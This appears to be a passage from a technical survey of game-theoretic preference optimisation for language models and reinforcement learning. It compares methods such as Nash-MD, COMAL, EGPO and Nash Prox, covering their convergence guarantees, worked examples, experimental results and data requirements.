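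Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback by running MPO for one round with each. On MT-bench-101, step-level feedback scored 6.63 and feedback on the finished conversation scored 6.46. Feedback at the end did better on four of the 13 skills, including mathematical reasoning, general reasoning and correcting an earlier answer. Surprisingly, step-level feedback gave slightly better results on asking users to clarify ambiguous requests (6.18 against 6.03), although this is close to Lang and colleagues' example of a turn that is hard to judge early. On the mathematics problems, the two kinds of feedback had identical scores on GSM8K and differed by only 0.14 percentage points on MATH.

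Education Dialogue supports the opposite conclusion, but judging too early does little to explain part of its result. One group of single-turn teachers learned from replies that the judge compared only after seeing how the conversation continued, and they still lost to teachers trained on whole conversations. Lang and colleagues offer two explanations. The continuations came from an older policy, so they became a poor guide as the teacher changed. Both replies also followed the same conversation, so the judge never compared that conversation with a completely different way of teaching the lesson. In the task with three endings, the same restriction makes "left" look better than "right".

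Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, study tasks that may continue indefinitely. The judge compares a random moment from one policy's behaviour with a random moment from the other's, not necessarily at the same step. The payoff then depends only on how often each policy takes each action in each state over the long run. Under a standard condition on the transitions, they prove that some policy that uses only the current state is unbeaten, even by policies with memory. A linear program can find such a policy in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

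For larger tasks they propose Hedged Policy Iteration, which applies multiplicative weights in each state, much like MPO. They compared it with Swamy and colleagues' SPO on 13 tasks of up to 2,048 steps. On 11 standard control tasks, a variant of their method learned significantly faster than SPO on seven and significantly slower on one. The other two tasks had cyclic preferences. In one, a walking robot's height was preferred to speed, speed to stability, and stability to height, so the best policy spends a third of its time on each. At regular intervals during training, the researchers trained new opponents to estimate each policy's exploitability. Over the whole of training, Hedged Policy Iteration produced less exploitable policies than SPO on both tasks.

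When Colaço Carr and colleagues averaged the feedback over longer stretches of an episode, performance fell in most tasks. But these tasks suit step-level feedback unusually well, because the judge's verdict on each step is correct by definition and the goal depends on the sum of those verdicts. In the standard control tasks, the algorithms also received the exact difference in reward between two steps, which is far more informative than a person's choice between them.

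The experiments favour step-level feedback when each step can be judged on its own, as in robot control or a conversation made up of separate requests. Feedback on the whole episode works better when the value of a step depends on how someone else reacts to it, as in teaching. In the one direct test on mathematics, the choice between them made little difference. One drawback of judging whole conversations is that the judge has to read much more text for each comparison.

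### Agents that use tools

The same problem has become more pressing with language-model agents, which may search the web or call other programs many times before answering. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) applies DPO to pairs of complete tool-using trajectories. This raises the probability of every action in the preferred trajectory relative to those in the rejected one, and the paper acknowledges that the supervision is coarse. Numerical rewards don't solve the problem by themselves. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a single score for the outcome can rank a successful run above a failed one but can't separate the useful tool calls within a run from the redundant or harmful ones.

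*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces scores with comparisons because scores become less informative as an agent improves. An AI judge gives nearly all the agent's attempts similar marks, say between 0.8 and 0.9, and random variation in the marks obscures the real differences. ArenaRL has the agent make 16 attempts at a task and ranks them in a knockout tournament. This takes about 30 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 120. The judge considers the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, but an attempt's rank still determines the credit for all of its steps. A knockout also produces a ranking even if preferences form a cycle, and the winner then depends partly on the draw.

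*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, keeps the tournament and adds credit for individual steps. The judge picks a winner and then names the steps that decided the comparison. These steps can receive up to twice the credit of the rest of the trajectory, and the judge's choices count for more in later rounds, where the opponents are stronger. This avoids Lang and colleagues' objection, because the judge has seen the whole trajectory before it assesses any step. However, the method gives extra credit only in attempts that rank above average. In the others, it blames good and bad steps equally.

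On a set of travel-planning tasks, ArenaFlow won 55.4% of comparisons with a baseline agent, and 48.6% without the step-level credit. ArenaRL won 35.9%, but much of the gap between the two systems comes from ArenaFlow's memory of successful strategies, without which ArenaFlow won 41.2%. One of the two models that judged this test was also the judge in training, which may have inflated the scores. The researchers also asked three people to mark the decisive steps in 200 comparisons. The judge's choices scored 79.5 out of 100 for agreement with theirs, on a measure that penalises both missing decisive steps and marking other steps as decisive.

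## Making the final policy converge, not only the average

The guarantee for SPO covers only the average of all the policies in a training run, meaning a random draw among them, so a developer who relies on the guarantee has to keep every policy ready to answer the next prompt. A language model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision, so a run of 1,000 updates would produce about 16 terabytes of models. Averaging the networks' weights produces a single model, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it because its behaviour isn't the average of the models' behaviours.

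People who use a system while it learns interact with its current policy, so the average policy is a poor guide to the behavior they see. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives this as a second reason to want last-iterate convergence.

### The regularised game

Many methods make the final policy converge by solving the regularised game instead, in which each player pays a penalty of weight τ on its KL divergence from the reference policy μ. Against a fixed opponent, this is the problem of maximising a reward with a KL penalty, and the win rate is the reward. The best response therefore has the same form as before. An equilibrium policy is a best response to itself, so it satisfies

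π(y) ∝ μ(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

The original game can have many equilibria, as it did when the task with three endings had several copies of C. Munos and colleagues prove that the regularised game has only one. To see why, suppose that π and π′ both satisfy the condition above. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

log π(y) − log π′(y) = (P(y ≻ π) − P(y ≻ π′))/τ + a constant.

Now multiply both sides by π(y) − π′(y) and add up over all y. The constant disappears, because both policies' probabilities sum to 1. The left side becomes KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π), and the right side becomes

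(P(π ≻ π) − P(π ≻ π′) − P(π′ ≻ π) + P(π′ ≻ π′))/τ = (1/2 − 1 + 1/2)/τ = 0.

Two divergences that sum to zero must both be zero, so π and π′ are the same policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* identifies this policy as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept economists introduced in 1995 for players who are more likely to choose better actions but don't always choose the best one.

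The table shows how the solution depends on τ in the task with three endings, with the coin-tossing policy as the reference.

| τ | A | B | C | Exploitability in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (reference policy) | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.075 |
| 1 | 53% | 21% | 25% | 0.060 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 8% | 40% | 0.036 |
| 0.01 | 31% | 12% | 57% | 0.006 |
| 0 (original game) | 29% | 14% | 57% | 0 |

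A smaller τ brings the solution closer to the original equilibrium. It also slows convergence, because it weakens the pull towards the reference policy, and this pull stops the learner from circling.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues introduced an algorithm for this game called Nash-MD. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that includes multiplicative weights. Each update begins by blending the current policy with the reference policy:

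β_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ).

This is a geometric mixture, since it multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of adding them. Nash-MD then applies a multiplicative-weights update to the blend, using win rates against the blend:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ β_t(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ β_t)).

In a one-step task, MTPO differs only in measuring win rates against the current policy.

Suppose the current policy reaches each ending a third of the time, with η = 1 and τ = 0.1. If the reference is the coin-tossing policy, the blend ends in A 34.9% of the time and in B and C 32.6% each. A wins 59.8% of comparisons against the blend. The new policy ends in A 38.4% of the time, in B 30.1% and in C 31.5%.

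If π\* is the regularised equilibrium, each update satisfies

KL(π\*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π\*‖π_t) + 2η².

A large step shrinks the existing error faster but adds more new error. With step sizes that decrease as 2/(τ(t + 2)), the divergence after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 updates if τ = 0.1, and after about 8 million if τ = 0.01. Unlike MTPO's bound, this one doesn't get worse when the reference policy gives some answers a tiny probability, but it assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for every answer.

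For language models, Munos and colleagues used a simpler version in which the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, with a fixed weight on the reference policy. A weight of 0 is ordinary self-play, and a weight of 1 means training against the reference policy alone. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged the summaries. The table shows how the model trained with a weight of 0.125 did against others.

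| Opponent | Win rate of Nash-MD |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 98.2% |
| Trained against the reference policy alone | 83.7% |
| Trained on a reward model | 59.8% |
| Trained by ordinary self-play | 59.2% |

This model won more than half its comparisons against each of the 13 others. The model trained against a single fixed opponent did badly even at what it was trained to do, beating the reference policy 94.3% of the time, the lowest figure for any trained model.

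The researchers also tried a substitute for averaging policies that takes little compute, a running average of the network's weights. The averaged model beat the latest model 66% of the time in one run but only 48% in another. They caution that they did not tune each method separately and that the reward-trained model learned from a different kind of judge, so the experiment is more an illustration than a ranking. It also compares only a fixed panel of models, so it gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

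### Why a fast rate may not help

A convergence rate measures how quickly a method approaches its target, but not how good that target is. In the three-ending task with τ = 0.1, a method that reaches the regularised equilibrium in 100 updates and one that needs 80,000 both end with an exploitability of 0.036. The duality gap of the regularised game is zero at that point, so a graph of the gap would not show the remaining exploitability.

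Solving the regularised game can even make a policy easier to beat. Suppose that the reference policy ends in A 27.3% of the time, in B 7.0% and in C 65.7%. The best response is B, which wins 52.2% of the time, so the exploitability is 0.022. With τ = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium ends in A 22.2% of the time, in B 11.1% and in C 66.7%. It uses A less because A does badly against a policy that ends in C so often. But A is the only ending that beats B, so B's win rate rises to 54.5%. The exploitability roughly doubles to 0.045, which is still within the earlier upper bound.

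One remedy is to use a very small τ from the start and accept slow convergence. Another is to solve an easier regularised game and then move the reference policy.

### Moving the reference policy

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, and Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, both solve a sequence of regularised games. After each round, the solution becomes the reference policy for the next. Let π_n be the reference policy in one round and π_{n+1} the solution, so that

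π_{n+1}(y) ∝ π_n(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π_{n+1})/τ).

If π\* is now an equilibrium policy of the original game, taking logarithms and averaging over π_{n+1} and then over π\* gives

KL(π\*‖π_{n+1}) = KL(π\*‖π_n) − KL(π_{n+1}‖π_n) − (P(π\* ≻ π_{n+1}) − 1/2)/τ.

Both subtracted terms are nonnegative because no policy beats π\*. Each round therefore brings the policy closer to π\*, unless the solution equals the reference policy, in which case the reference policy is already an equilibrium. The argument works for any positive τ, so τ doesn't have to shrink during training. The starting policy must give some probability to every answer that has positive probability under π\*.

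Here are the first five rounds in the task with three endings, with τ = 0.1 and exact solutions.

| Round | A | B | C | KL divergence of π\* from the policy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.233 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 51.7% | 8.0% | 40.3% | 0.113 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 38.6% | 5.5% | 55.9% | 0.064 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 7.0% | 65.7% | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 22.2% | 11.1% | 66.7% | 0.020 | 0.045 |
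| 5 | 22.6% | 15.6% | 61.8% | 0.010 | 0.033 |

The divergence roughly halves each round, but exploitability jumps in round 4, the example from above. Later rounds bring exploitability down to zero. A developer who can run only a few rounds has no guarantee that the last one made the policy harder to beat.

The two methods solve each round in similar ways. The magnetic update picks the policy with the highest value of

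P(π ≻ π_k) − τ KL(π‖μ) − KL(π‖π_k)/η,

where π_k is the current policy and μ, the "magnet", is the reference policy for the round. The divergence from the round's solution shrinks by a factor of 1 + ητ per update. This is called linear convergence: each further decimal place of accuracy costs the same number of updates. However, the step size η can be at most τ/L², where L measures how sharply the payoffs respond to a change of policy. With L = 1 and τ = 0.1, the divergence falls a hundredfold in about 460 updates. With τ = 0.01, it takes about 46,000.

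COMAL's inner algorithm has a similar guarantee. Liu and colleagues prove that the whole procedure still converges if each round is solved only approximately, provided each round makes enough progress. Neither paper proves how many rounds are necessary.

To save memory, the language-model version of magnetic preference optimisation also freezes the opponent during each round, then replaces it together with the reference policy. If a round ran to completion, the resulting policy would be proportional to π_n(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π_n)/τ). This is the multiplicative-weights update with a step size of 1/τ, which circles the equilibrium. The convergence proof therefore doesn't cover the version that produced the language-model results.

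### Experiments with a moving reference

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with Kuhn poker, a three-card game. They plotted the duality gap of the latest policy during training, and standard deep reinforcement learning methods converged poorly even in this small game.

Liu and colleagues used three answers that beat one another in a cycle, with win probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The equilibrium gives two answers probability 4/11 each and the third 3/11. Three methods without a fixed reference policy, including iterative versions of DPO, moved around the equilibrium and away from it. INPO, which solves the regularised game with a fixed reference policy, settled at a constant distance from the equilibrium. COMAL's equilibrium gap fell below one billionth within a few thousand updates, while plain mirror descent's stayed above 0.1.

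They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 iterations, updating COMAL's reference policy after every six. The judge was an equal mixture of two reward models, so its preferences could form cycles. The baselines included IPO, which is related to DPO but doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, and an iterative version of IPO that resets the reference policy at every iteration.

| Opponent | COMAL's win rate against it | Opponent's win rate against the original model |
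|---|---|---|
| DPO | 79% | 92% |
| IPO | 78% | 93% |
| INPO | 64% | 93% |
| Iterative IPO | 60% | 94% |

COMAL beat the original model 90% of the time, less often than any of these opponents did, but it beat all of them. Ranking the models only by their win rate against the original model would have put COMAL last.

Some of COMAL's lead may come from its training schedule. It used light regularisation for the first six iterations and much heavier regularisation afterwards, while each baseline kept one setting throughout. With light regularisation, INPO and iterative IPO deteriorated quickly after the sixth iteration, so the comparison uses their best earlier versions. A second experiment, with Qwen2.5-7B, used the same regularisation for every method. COMAL's lead was smaller but still clear, with win rates of 57% against iterative IPO and 58% against INPO. Both experiments evaluated the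 models with the same judge used to train them.

In their safety experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, for three rounds and scored its answers with a published harmfulness model, where lower scores are safer. On one set of prompts, the score fell from 6.4 before training to −3.8, −9.0 and −11.4 after successive rounds. A model trained on the same number of prompts without self-play reached only −4.2. GPT-4o rated the final model's answers better than the original's in 79.5% of comparisons and worse in 9.6%.

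Keeping the reference policy fixed gave noticeably worse results. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the regularised equilibrium. A simpler explanation is that updating the reference lets the model move further from its starting point, which would help on a task like this even if preferences had no cycles and the policy were nowhere near an equilibrium.

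### Looking ahead

Moving the reference policy works because each round's solution, π_{n+1}, is a response to itself and so appears on both sides of its formula. Multiplicative weights instead computes a response to the old policy, but the opponent has also changed by the time the update is complete. An extragradient method estimates the opponent's next policy and computes a response to that estimate.

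Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, apply this idea to the regularised game. Each update has two steps. A trial step produces a look-ahead policy π̃:

π̃(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π_t)).

The real step starts again from π_t, but uses win rates against π̃:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π̃)).

The effect is visible even without the penalty. In the task with three endings, a policy that reaches each ending equally often moves to 36.6%, 30.8% and 32.6% after one look-ahead update with η = 1. These percentages are within half a percentage point of those from the ordinary multiplicative-weights update, but the policy now spirals inward instead of outward. The product a² × b × c⁴, which is largest at the equilibrium, rises by 1.8% instead of falling by 1.8%.

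EGPO's divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per update. Unlike in the magnetic update, η doesn't have to shrink along with τ. With η = 0.25, a hundredfold reduction in the divergence takes about 180 updates if τ = 0.1 and about 1,800 if τ = 0.01, where the magnetic update's guarantee requires 46,000. Zhou and colleagues set τ in proportion to the duality gap they want in the original game, ε, and reach it after roughly 1/ε updates, though each update requires two sets of win rates.

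EGPO also avoids a source of error in many algorithms, which define the next policy as the solution of an inner optimisation problem. A neural network can solve that problem only approximately, with a few gradient steps, and the errors accumulate. Zhou and colleagues show that each EGPO step is equivalent to a single gradient step on a version of the IPO loss. But Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this equivalence requires sampling answers uniformly from all possible answers. For a language model, almost every such sample would be gibberish.

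### Proximal-point methods

Tiapkin and colleagues study policies whose answer probabilities depend on shared parameters, as in a neural network, instead of being set separately for each answer. They prove that, under some technical conditions, simple self-play on the regularised game converges at a linear rate if τ is large enough relative to how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. They don't know whether convergence requires a large τ or only their proof does. In their experiments with small τ, though, exploitability in the regularised game did not fall steadily.

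Their solution is to add a second penalty, of weight τ′, for moving away from the policy π_k at the end of the previous round. Together, the two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty of weight τ + τ′ for moving away from a geometric blend of μ and π_k. Each round therefore has strong regularisation even when τ is small. The policies converge to the equilibrium for the original τ, because the second penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing. If each round is solved exactly, the divergence shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + τ/(2τ′) per round.

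This is the proximal-point method, a standard technique in optimisation. COMAL is the same method without the fixed penalty, which is why it reaches the original equilibrium and this version doesn't. Mirror prox approximates each proximal step with two quick responses, much like EGPO's look-ahead. The first version of Tiapkin and colleagues' paper, in May 2025, presented their work in terms of mirror prox.

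The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a slowly moving average of the network's weights as π_k, so it needs no separate rounds. On a simulated problem whose preferences vary with the context, Nash Prox with τ′ = 10τ reached lower average regularised exploitability over 25 runs than EGPO, Nash-MD and two other methods. EGPO's look-ahead did not stabilise training when a neural network represented the policy.

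The researchers also trained Gemma-3-4B, with a larger Gemma model as the judge. Nash Prox beat online IPO 56.3% of the time and online DPO 53.4%, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. Online IPO is equivalent to their simple self-play method, so the comparison with it is a fairly direct test of the second penalty. They left out Nash-MD and EGPO because the available implementations would have taken about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. For Nash-MD, most of that time goes into sampling from the geometric mixture.

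### Convergence without regularisation

Optimistic multiplicative weights uses no reference policy at all. It takes a look-ahead step like EGPO's, but reuses the win rates from the previous round for it, so each round needs only one new set:

π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π̃_{t−1})),

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π̃_t)).

OMPO relies on the same kind of prediction. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the final policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game at a linear rate, after an initial period in which it may oscillate. The step size times the largest margin must be below 1/2. In the task with three endings, this allows η = 1, and near the equilibrium the policy's distance to it then falls tenfold about every 400 rounds.

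Both the initial period and the rate depend on the game, particularly on p, the smallest probability in the equilibrium policy. A 2020 result for games with a single equilibrium had an initial period proportional to n^(4/p), where n is the number of options. For three options and p = 1/7, that factor is about 23 trillion, while the corresponding factor in Chen and colleagues' bound, 1/p⁶, is about 118,000. The initial period is so long because the policy can drift to a point where some options have almost no probability, and those options take a long time to recover.

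The theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives every option a positive probability. This assumption holds in the task with three endings, but it fails if we add an ending that loses to all the others, or whenever there is a Condorcet winner. If an equilibrium uses every option, then every option must win exactly half the time against that equilibrium. For a language model, this would include every nonsensical answer. The 2020 result does cover the case of a Condorcet winner when there are no ties, but with the much worse constants. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't extend to all preferences.

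They tested the algorithm on random games, using a table of probabilities for those with 10 options and a neural network for those with 100. With the table, its duality gap fell at a linear rate in every game. Methods with a fixed penalty (τ = 0.001) stopped improving at a level that depended on τ. Three methods that require an inner optimisation, including magnetic preference optimisation, didn't converge with 10 inner steps, even though they took 3 to 10 times as long to run. The researchers built most of these games to have an equilibrium that uses every option, so the tests favour optimistic multiplicative weights. They didn't have the computing resources to test the algorithm on a language model.

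### Comparing the guarantees

The table lists the proved results. "Linear" refers to the number of updates, and the τ column shows how that number grows as τ shrinks.

| Method | Game solved | Policy covered | Rate | Updates needed as τ shrinks | Preferences in the proof | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Original | Average | 1/√T | No τ | Exact or noisy | Many |
| MTPO | Regularised | Final | 1/T | 1/τ² | Exact | Many |
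| Nash-MD | Regularised | Final | 1/T | 1/τ² | Exact | One |
| Magnetic preference optimisation | Original, by moving the reference | Final | Linear within a round, none proved across rounds | 1/τ² within a round | Exact | One |
| COMAL | Original, by moving the reference | Final | Linear within a round, none proved across rounds | 1/τ² within a round | Exact | One |
| EGPO | Regularised | Final | Linear, down to a noise level | 1/τ | Exact or noisy | One |
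| Proximal point | Regularised | Final | Linear across rounds | Depends on τ′ and the policy class | Exact or noisy | One |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Final | Linear after an initial period | No τ | Exact | One |

A one-step method can handle a longer task by treating each complete trajectory as a single option, as the calculations in this section do. But the number of trajectories grows exponentially with episode length, and only SPO and MTPO have a proof that updates at individual states are enough.

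Noise changes the comparison more than the linear rates suggest. If each estimated win rate has an error with variance σ², EGPO's divergence stops shrinking at a level proportional to σ²/(ητ²). Reducing τ tenfold to get closer to the original equilibrium raises that level a hundredfold, unless the learner also collects many more comparisons. Tiapkin and colleagues make the need for more comparisons explicit by using increasingly large batches as training goes on.

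A learner that observes only the noisy results of its own choices also faces a general limit on how fast its final policy can converge. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions*, the average policy's error can shrink as t^(−1/2) over t rounds, but the final policy's error can shrink no faster than t^(−1/3) in expectation, or t^(−1/4) for a guarantee that holds with high probability. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 would take 10,000 rounds for the average policy, a million for the final policy in expectation and 100 million with high probability. The same paper gives an algorithm that restores the t^(−1/2) rate for the final policy if the learner also sees its opponent's choices. In self-play the learner has this information because it generates both answers, but none of the methods in the table uses that algorithm.

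## How much data is needed when dynamics and preferences are unknown

Most of the convergence guarantees so far bound the number of policy updates and assume exact win rates. A real learner has to estimate the win rates, and often the transitions too, so it needs episodes in the environment and comparisons by the judge as well as policy updates, and each has to be counted separately. Estimating a single win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons, so even one update that the theory treats as exact can require many comparisons.

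The limiting factor is often the number of policy updates when training a large language model, the number of episodes when training a physical robot, and the number of comparisons when people judge. These three numbers can differ widely. For example, SPO's queue produces up to 100 comparisons from each new episode, while an algorithm that updates its policy only 20 times may need millions of comparisons per update.

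### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the two-copies construction, also studied the easier case in which a hidden reward generates the comparisons. Their preference-to-reward interface sits between the judge and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards. The algorithm runs episodes and requests rewards as usual, and the interface supplies them as follows:

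1. Before training, it runs a random policy once and keeps the trajectory as a baseline.
2. It maintains a set of candidate reward functions that fit the judge's verdicts so far.
3. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether the candidates nearly agree on how far that reward exceeds the baseline's. If they do, it returns the difference without consulting the judge.
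4. If the candidates disagree, the judge compares the trajectory with the baseline many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a difference in reward, returns it, and drops the candidates that don't fit.

The repeated verdicts in the last step must be independent, so in practice they would have to come from different people.

The algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with the true rewards. The number of comparisons depends on the eluder dimension, which measures how often the candidates can still disagree. This dimension is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which, for each trajectory, some two candidates nearly agree on all the earlier ones but differ noticeably on that one. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the eluder dimension is roughly d.

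This result covers tasks with many steps. For a task with finitely many states S and actions A, where the judge compares single actions in their states, the bounds are

H³|S||A|/ε² episodes and H²|S|²|A|²/(α²ε²) comparisons,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here ε is the acceptable loss in expected return, and α is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into win probabilities.

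For a task with 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions, rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and ε = 0.1, the slope of the logistic function is at least about 0.2, and the formulas give 50 million episodes and 65 billion comparisons. So learning through the interface can still require more comparisons than episodes. The interface helps most when the reward is much simpler than the dynamics. If the reward is a weighted sum of five features, the number of comparisons falls to about 6.5 million, while the number of episodes stays at 50 million.

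Comparing whole trajectories can make α very small. If returns differ by up to 10 points, the logistic function's smallest slope, α, is about 0.00005, and the factor 1/α² is almost 500 million. This factor can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, though Wang and colleagues conjecture that a better analysis could avoid this growth.

Collecting several verdicts per episode can also reduce the number of episodes needed. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies K episodes of many steps, with a hidden reward and M verdicts per episode from different sources. It gives a regret bound of order √(K/M) + ω, where ω limits each source's total deviation from an ideal judge. With accurate sources, collecting four verdicts per episode instead of one would halve the regret. But adding verdicts can't keep reducing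 regret indefinitely if the transitions are unknown, because verdicts contain no information about transitions. Even a learner that knows the reward exactly can have regret of order √K while it finds out which of two actions more often leads to a good state.

### Two routes for general preferences

Without a reward to maximize, the learner has to find an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues give one method for judges who compare only final states and another for judges who compare whole trajectories. Both methods apply to problems with many steps and unknown transitions.

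The first method uses algorithms for adversarial Markov decision processes. In these problems the transitions are unknown but fixed, while an adversary may change the reward function before every episode. A good algorithm still has low regret compared with the best fixed Markov policy.

Two such learners play the preference game, each in its own copy of the task. In each round, both run one episode and the judge compares their final states. As in sparring, each learner receives the verdict as its reward, here at the end of the episode. This reward is noisy but ordinary, and the reward function changes between episodes only because the opponent changes. Neither learner can affect the other's transitions, so the difficulty that Bai and colleagues found in ordinary Markov games doesn't arise.

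The no-regret argument for sparring then applies. If each learner's regret over K rounds is at most βK^(1−c), then

K = (4β/ε)^(1/c)

rounds are enough for a duality gap of at most ε, with high probability. For finite tasks, an existing algorithm has regret of order √(|S|²|A|H³K). Substituting β = √(|S|²|A|H³) and c = 1/2 gives a total of order

|S|²|A|H³/ε² rounds.

Each round uses two episodes and one comparison. In a task with 10 steps, 100 states and 5 actions, the formula gives about 5 billion rounds for ε = 0.1, far too many for human judges. But the method is computationally efficient and does not need to model the preferences.

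The approach extends to tasks with infinitely many states if the transitions and rewards are linear in d known features, but the available regret bound is much weaker. Regret grows as K^(6/7) in the number of rounds K, so the number of rounds needed is of order d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of rounds by 128.

When the judge compares whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues use optimistic maximum likelihood estimation. The learner starts with a set of possible transition functions and a set of possible preference functions, and keeps the candidates that explain its data almost as well as the best one does. It then plans with a favourable one of these, runs the resulting policies and adds the new data. The policies are good if the candidate's favourable forecast was right, and otherwise the new episodes or verdicts help to rule that candidate out.

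The amount of data is the sum of two terms, one for learning the transitions and one for learning the preferences, and both grow as 1/ε². The second term is of order

d_M × log|M| / ε²,

where M is the set of candidate preference functions and d_M is its eluder dimension. The method needs some structure in the preferences, because without any, every pair of trajectories could have an unrelated win probability. Ten binary choices produce 1,024 trajectories and more than 500,000 pairs, and each extra choice roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

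Chen and colleagues had already proposed an optimistic method for whole-trajectory preferences in 2022. Their algorithm evaluates a transition model by how well it predicts the average value of the next state, instead of the full distribution over next states. It then chooses exploratory policies by solving an optimistic planning problem. They prove a lower bound showing that the algorithm needs close to the least possible data in the linear case. According to Wang and colleagues, however, the algorithm is computationally inefficient in general, even with finitely many states and actions. Their own optimistic method applies to a wider range of tasks, including some in which the learner can't observe the full state, but it also relies on a search over candidate models that would be hard to do for a large neural network.

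### From estimation error to exploitability

Once a learner has estimated the preferences, it can solve the estimated game. The remaining question is how exploitable the solution is in the real one. Suppose that P̂ is the estimated preference function, that it satisfies P̂(x ≻ y) + P̂(y ≻ x) = 1, and that π̂ is an equilibrium policy for it. For any opponent π′,

P(π′ ≻ π̂) − 1/2 = [P(π′ ≻ π̂) − P̂(π′ ≻ π̂)] + [P̂(π′ ≻ π̂) − 1/2].

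The second bracket is never positive, because no policy beats π̂ in the estimated game. If every estimated probability is within ε of its true value, the first bracket is at most ε, so e(π̂) ≤ ε.

In the task with three endings, about 6,000 comparisons of each pair of endings (18,000 in total) are enough to estimate all three win probabilities to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. The resulting policy has an exploitability of at most 0.02. Reducing this bound to 0.002 would take 100 times as many comparisons, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

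Errors in the estimated transitions add to this limit. Suppose the learner also estimates the dynamics, and its distribution over next states has a total variation error of at most 0.002 at each of 10 steps. This means that the probability it gives any event at a step is off by at most 0.002. These errors can add up over the steps, so the distribution of each policy's trajectories is off by at most 0.02. The win rate depends on both players' trajectories, so the limit on exploitability becomes ε + 0.04.

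In the original game, exploitability can be as large as the estimation error. Suppose that answer Y beats answer X 52% of the time, but the learner estimates that X wins 50.1% of the time. This error of 2.1 percentage points leads the learner to always choose X, which has an exploitability of 0.02.

A KL penalty prevents such sudden changes of policy. Suppose that the reference policy gives X and Y equal probability, τ = 0.1, and Y beats X 52% of the time. If the learner mistakenly estimates that the two answers tie, it keeps the reference policy. The best response to that policy in the true regularised game earns only 0.0005 more than 1/2. If Y instead wins 54% of the time, this gain rises to 0.002, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

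Lee and colleagues prove that this quadratic relationship holds in general for one-step games with a suitable penalty. The main idea is easiest to see with a KL penalty and a direct estimate of the preferences. Let π̂ solve the estimated regularised game, and let π̃ be the best response to it in the true one. Let X now stand for the amount by which π̃'s payoff exceeds 1/2, and let Δ(x, y) = P̂(x ≻ y) − P(x ≻ y) be the estimation error. Averages over policies extend Δ in the usual way. The proof has four steps:

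1. Because π̂ is unbeaten in the estimated game and the penalties are the same in both games, X ≤ Δ(π̂, π̃).
2. Swapping the two answers flips the sign of Δ, so Δ(π̂, π̂) = 0. Subtracting this zero shows that only the difference between π̃ and π̂ matters. If π̂'s average error against any single answer is at most ε, then X ≤ εD, where D = Σ |π̃(y) − π̂(y)|.
3. The penalty makes it costly for a best response to be far from π̂. A standard inequality for the KL divergence gives X ≥ τD²/2, so D ≤ √(2X/τ).
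4. Combining the last two steps gives X ≤ ε√(2X/τ), and therefore X ≤ 2ε²/τ.

The third step fails without a penalty because the best response could then be completely different from π̂ and still gain very little. Lee and colleagues' proof covers any strongly convex penalty, meaning one with at least a fixed amount of curvature. Earlier proofs relied on the exact formula for the best response under a KL penalty. When the preference probabilities are a nonlinear function of the estimated quantities, the proof has an extra error term, which is also quadratic.

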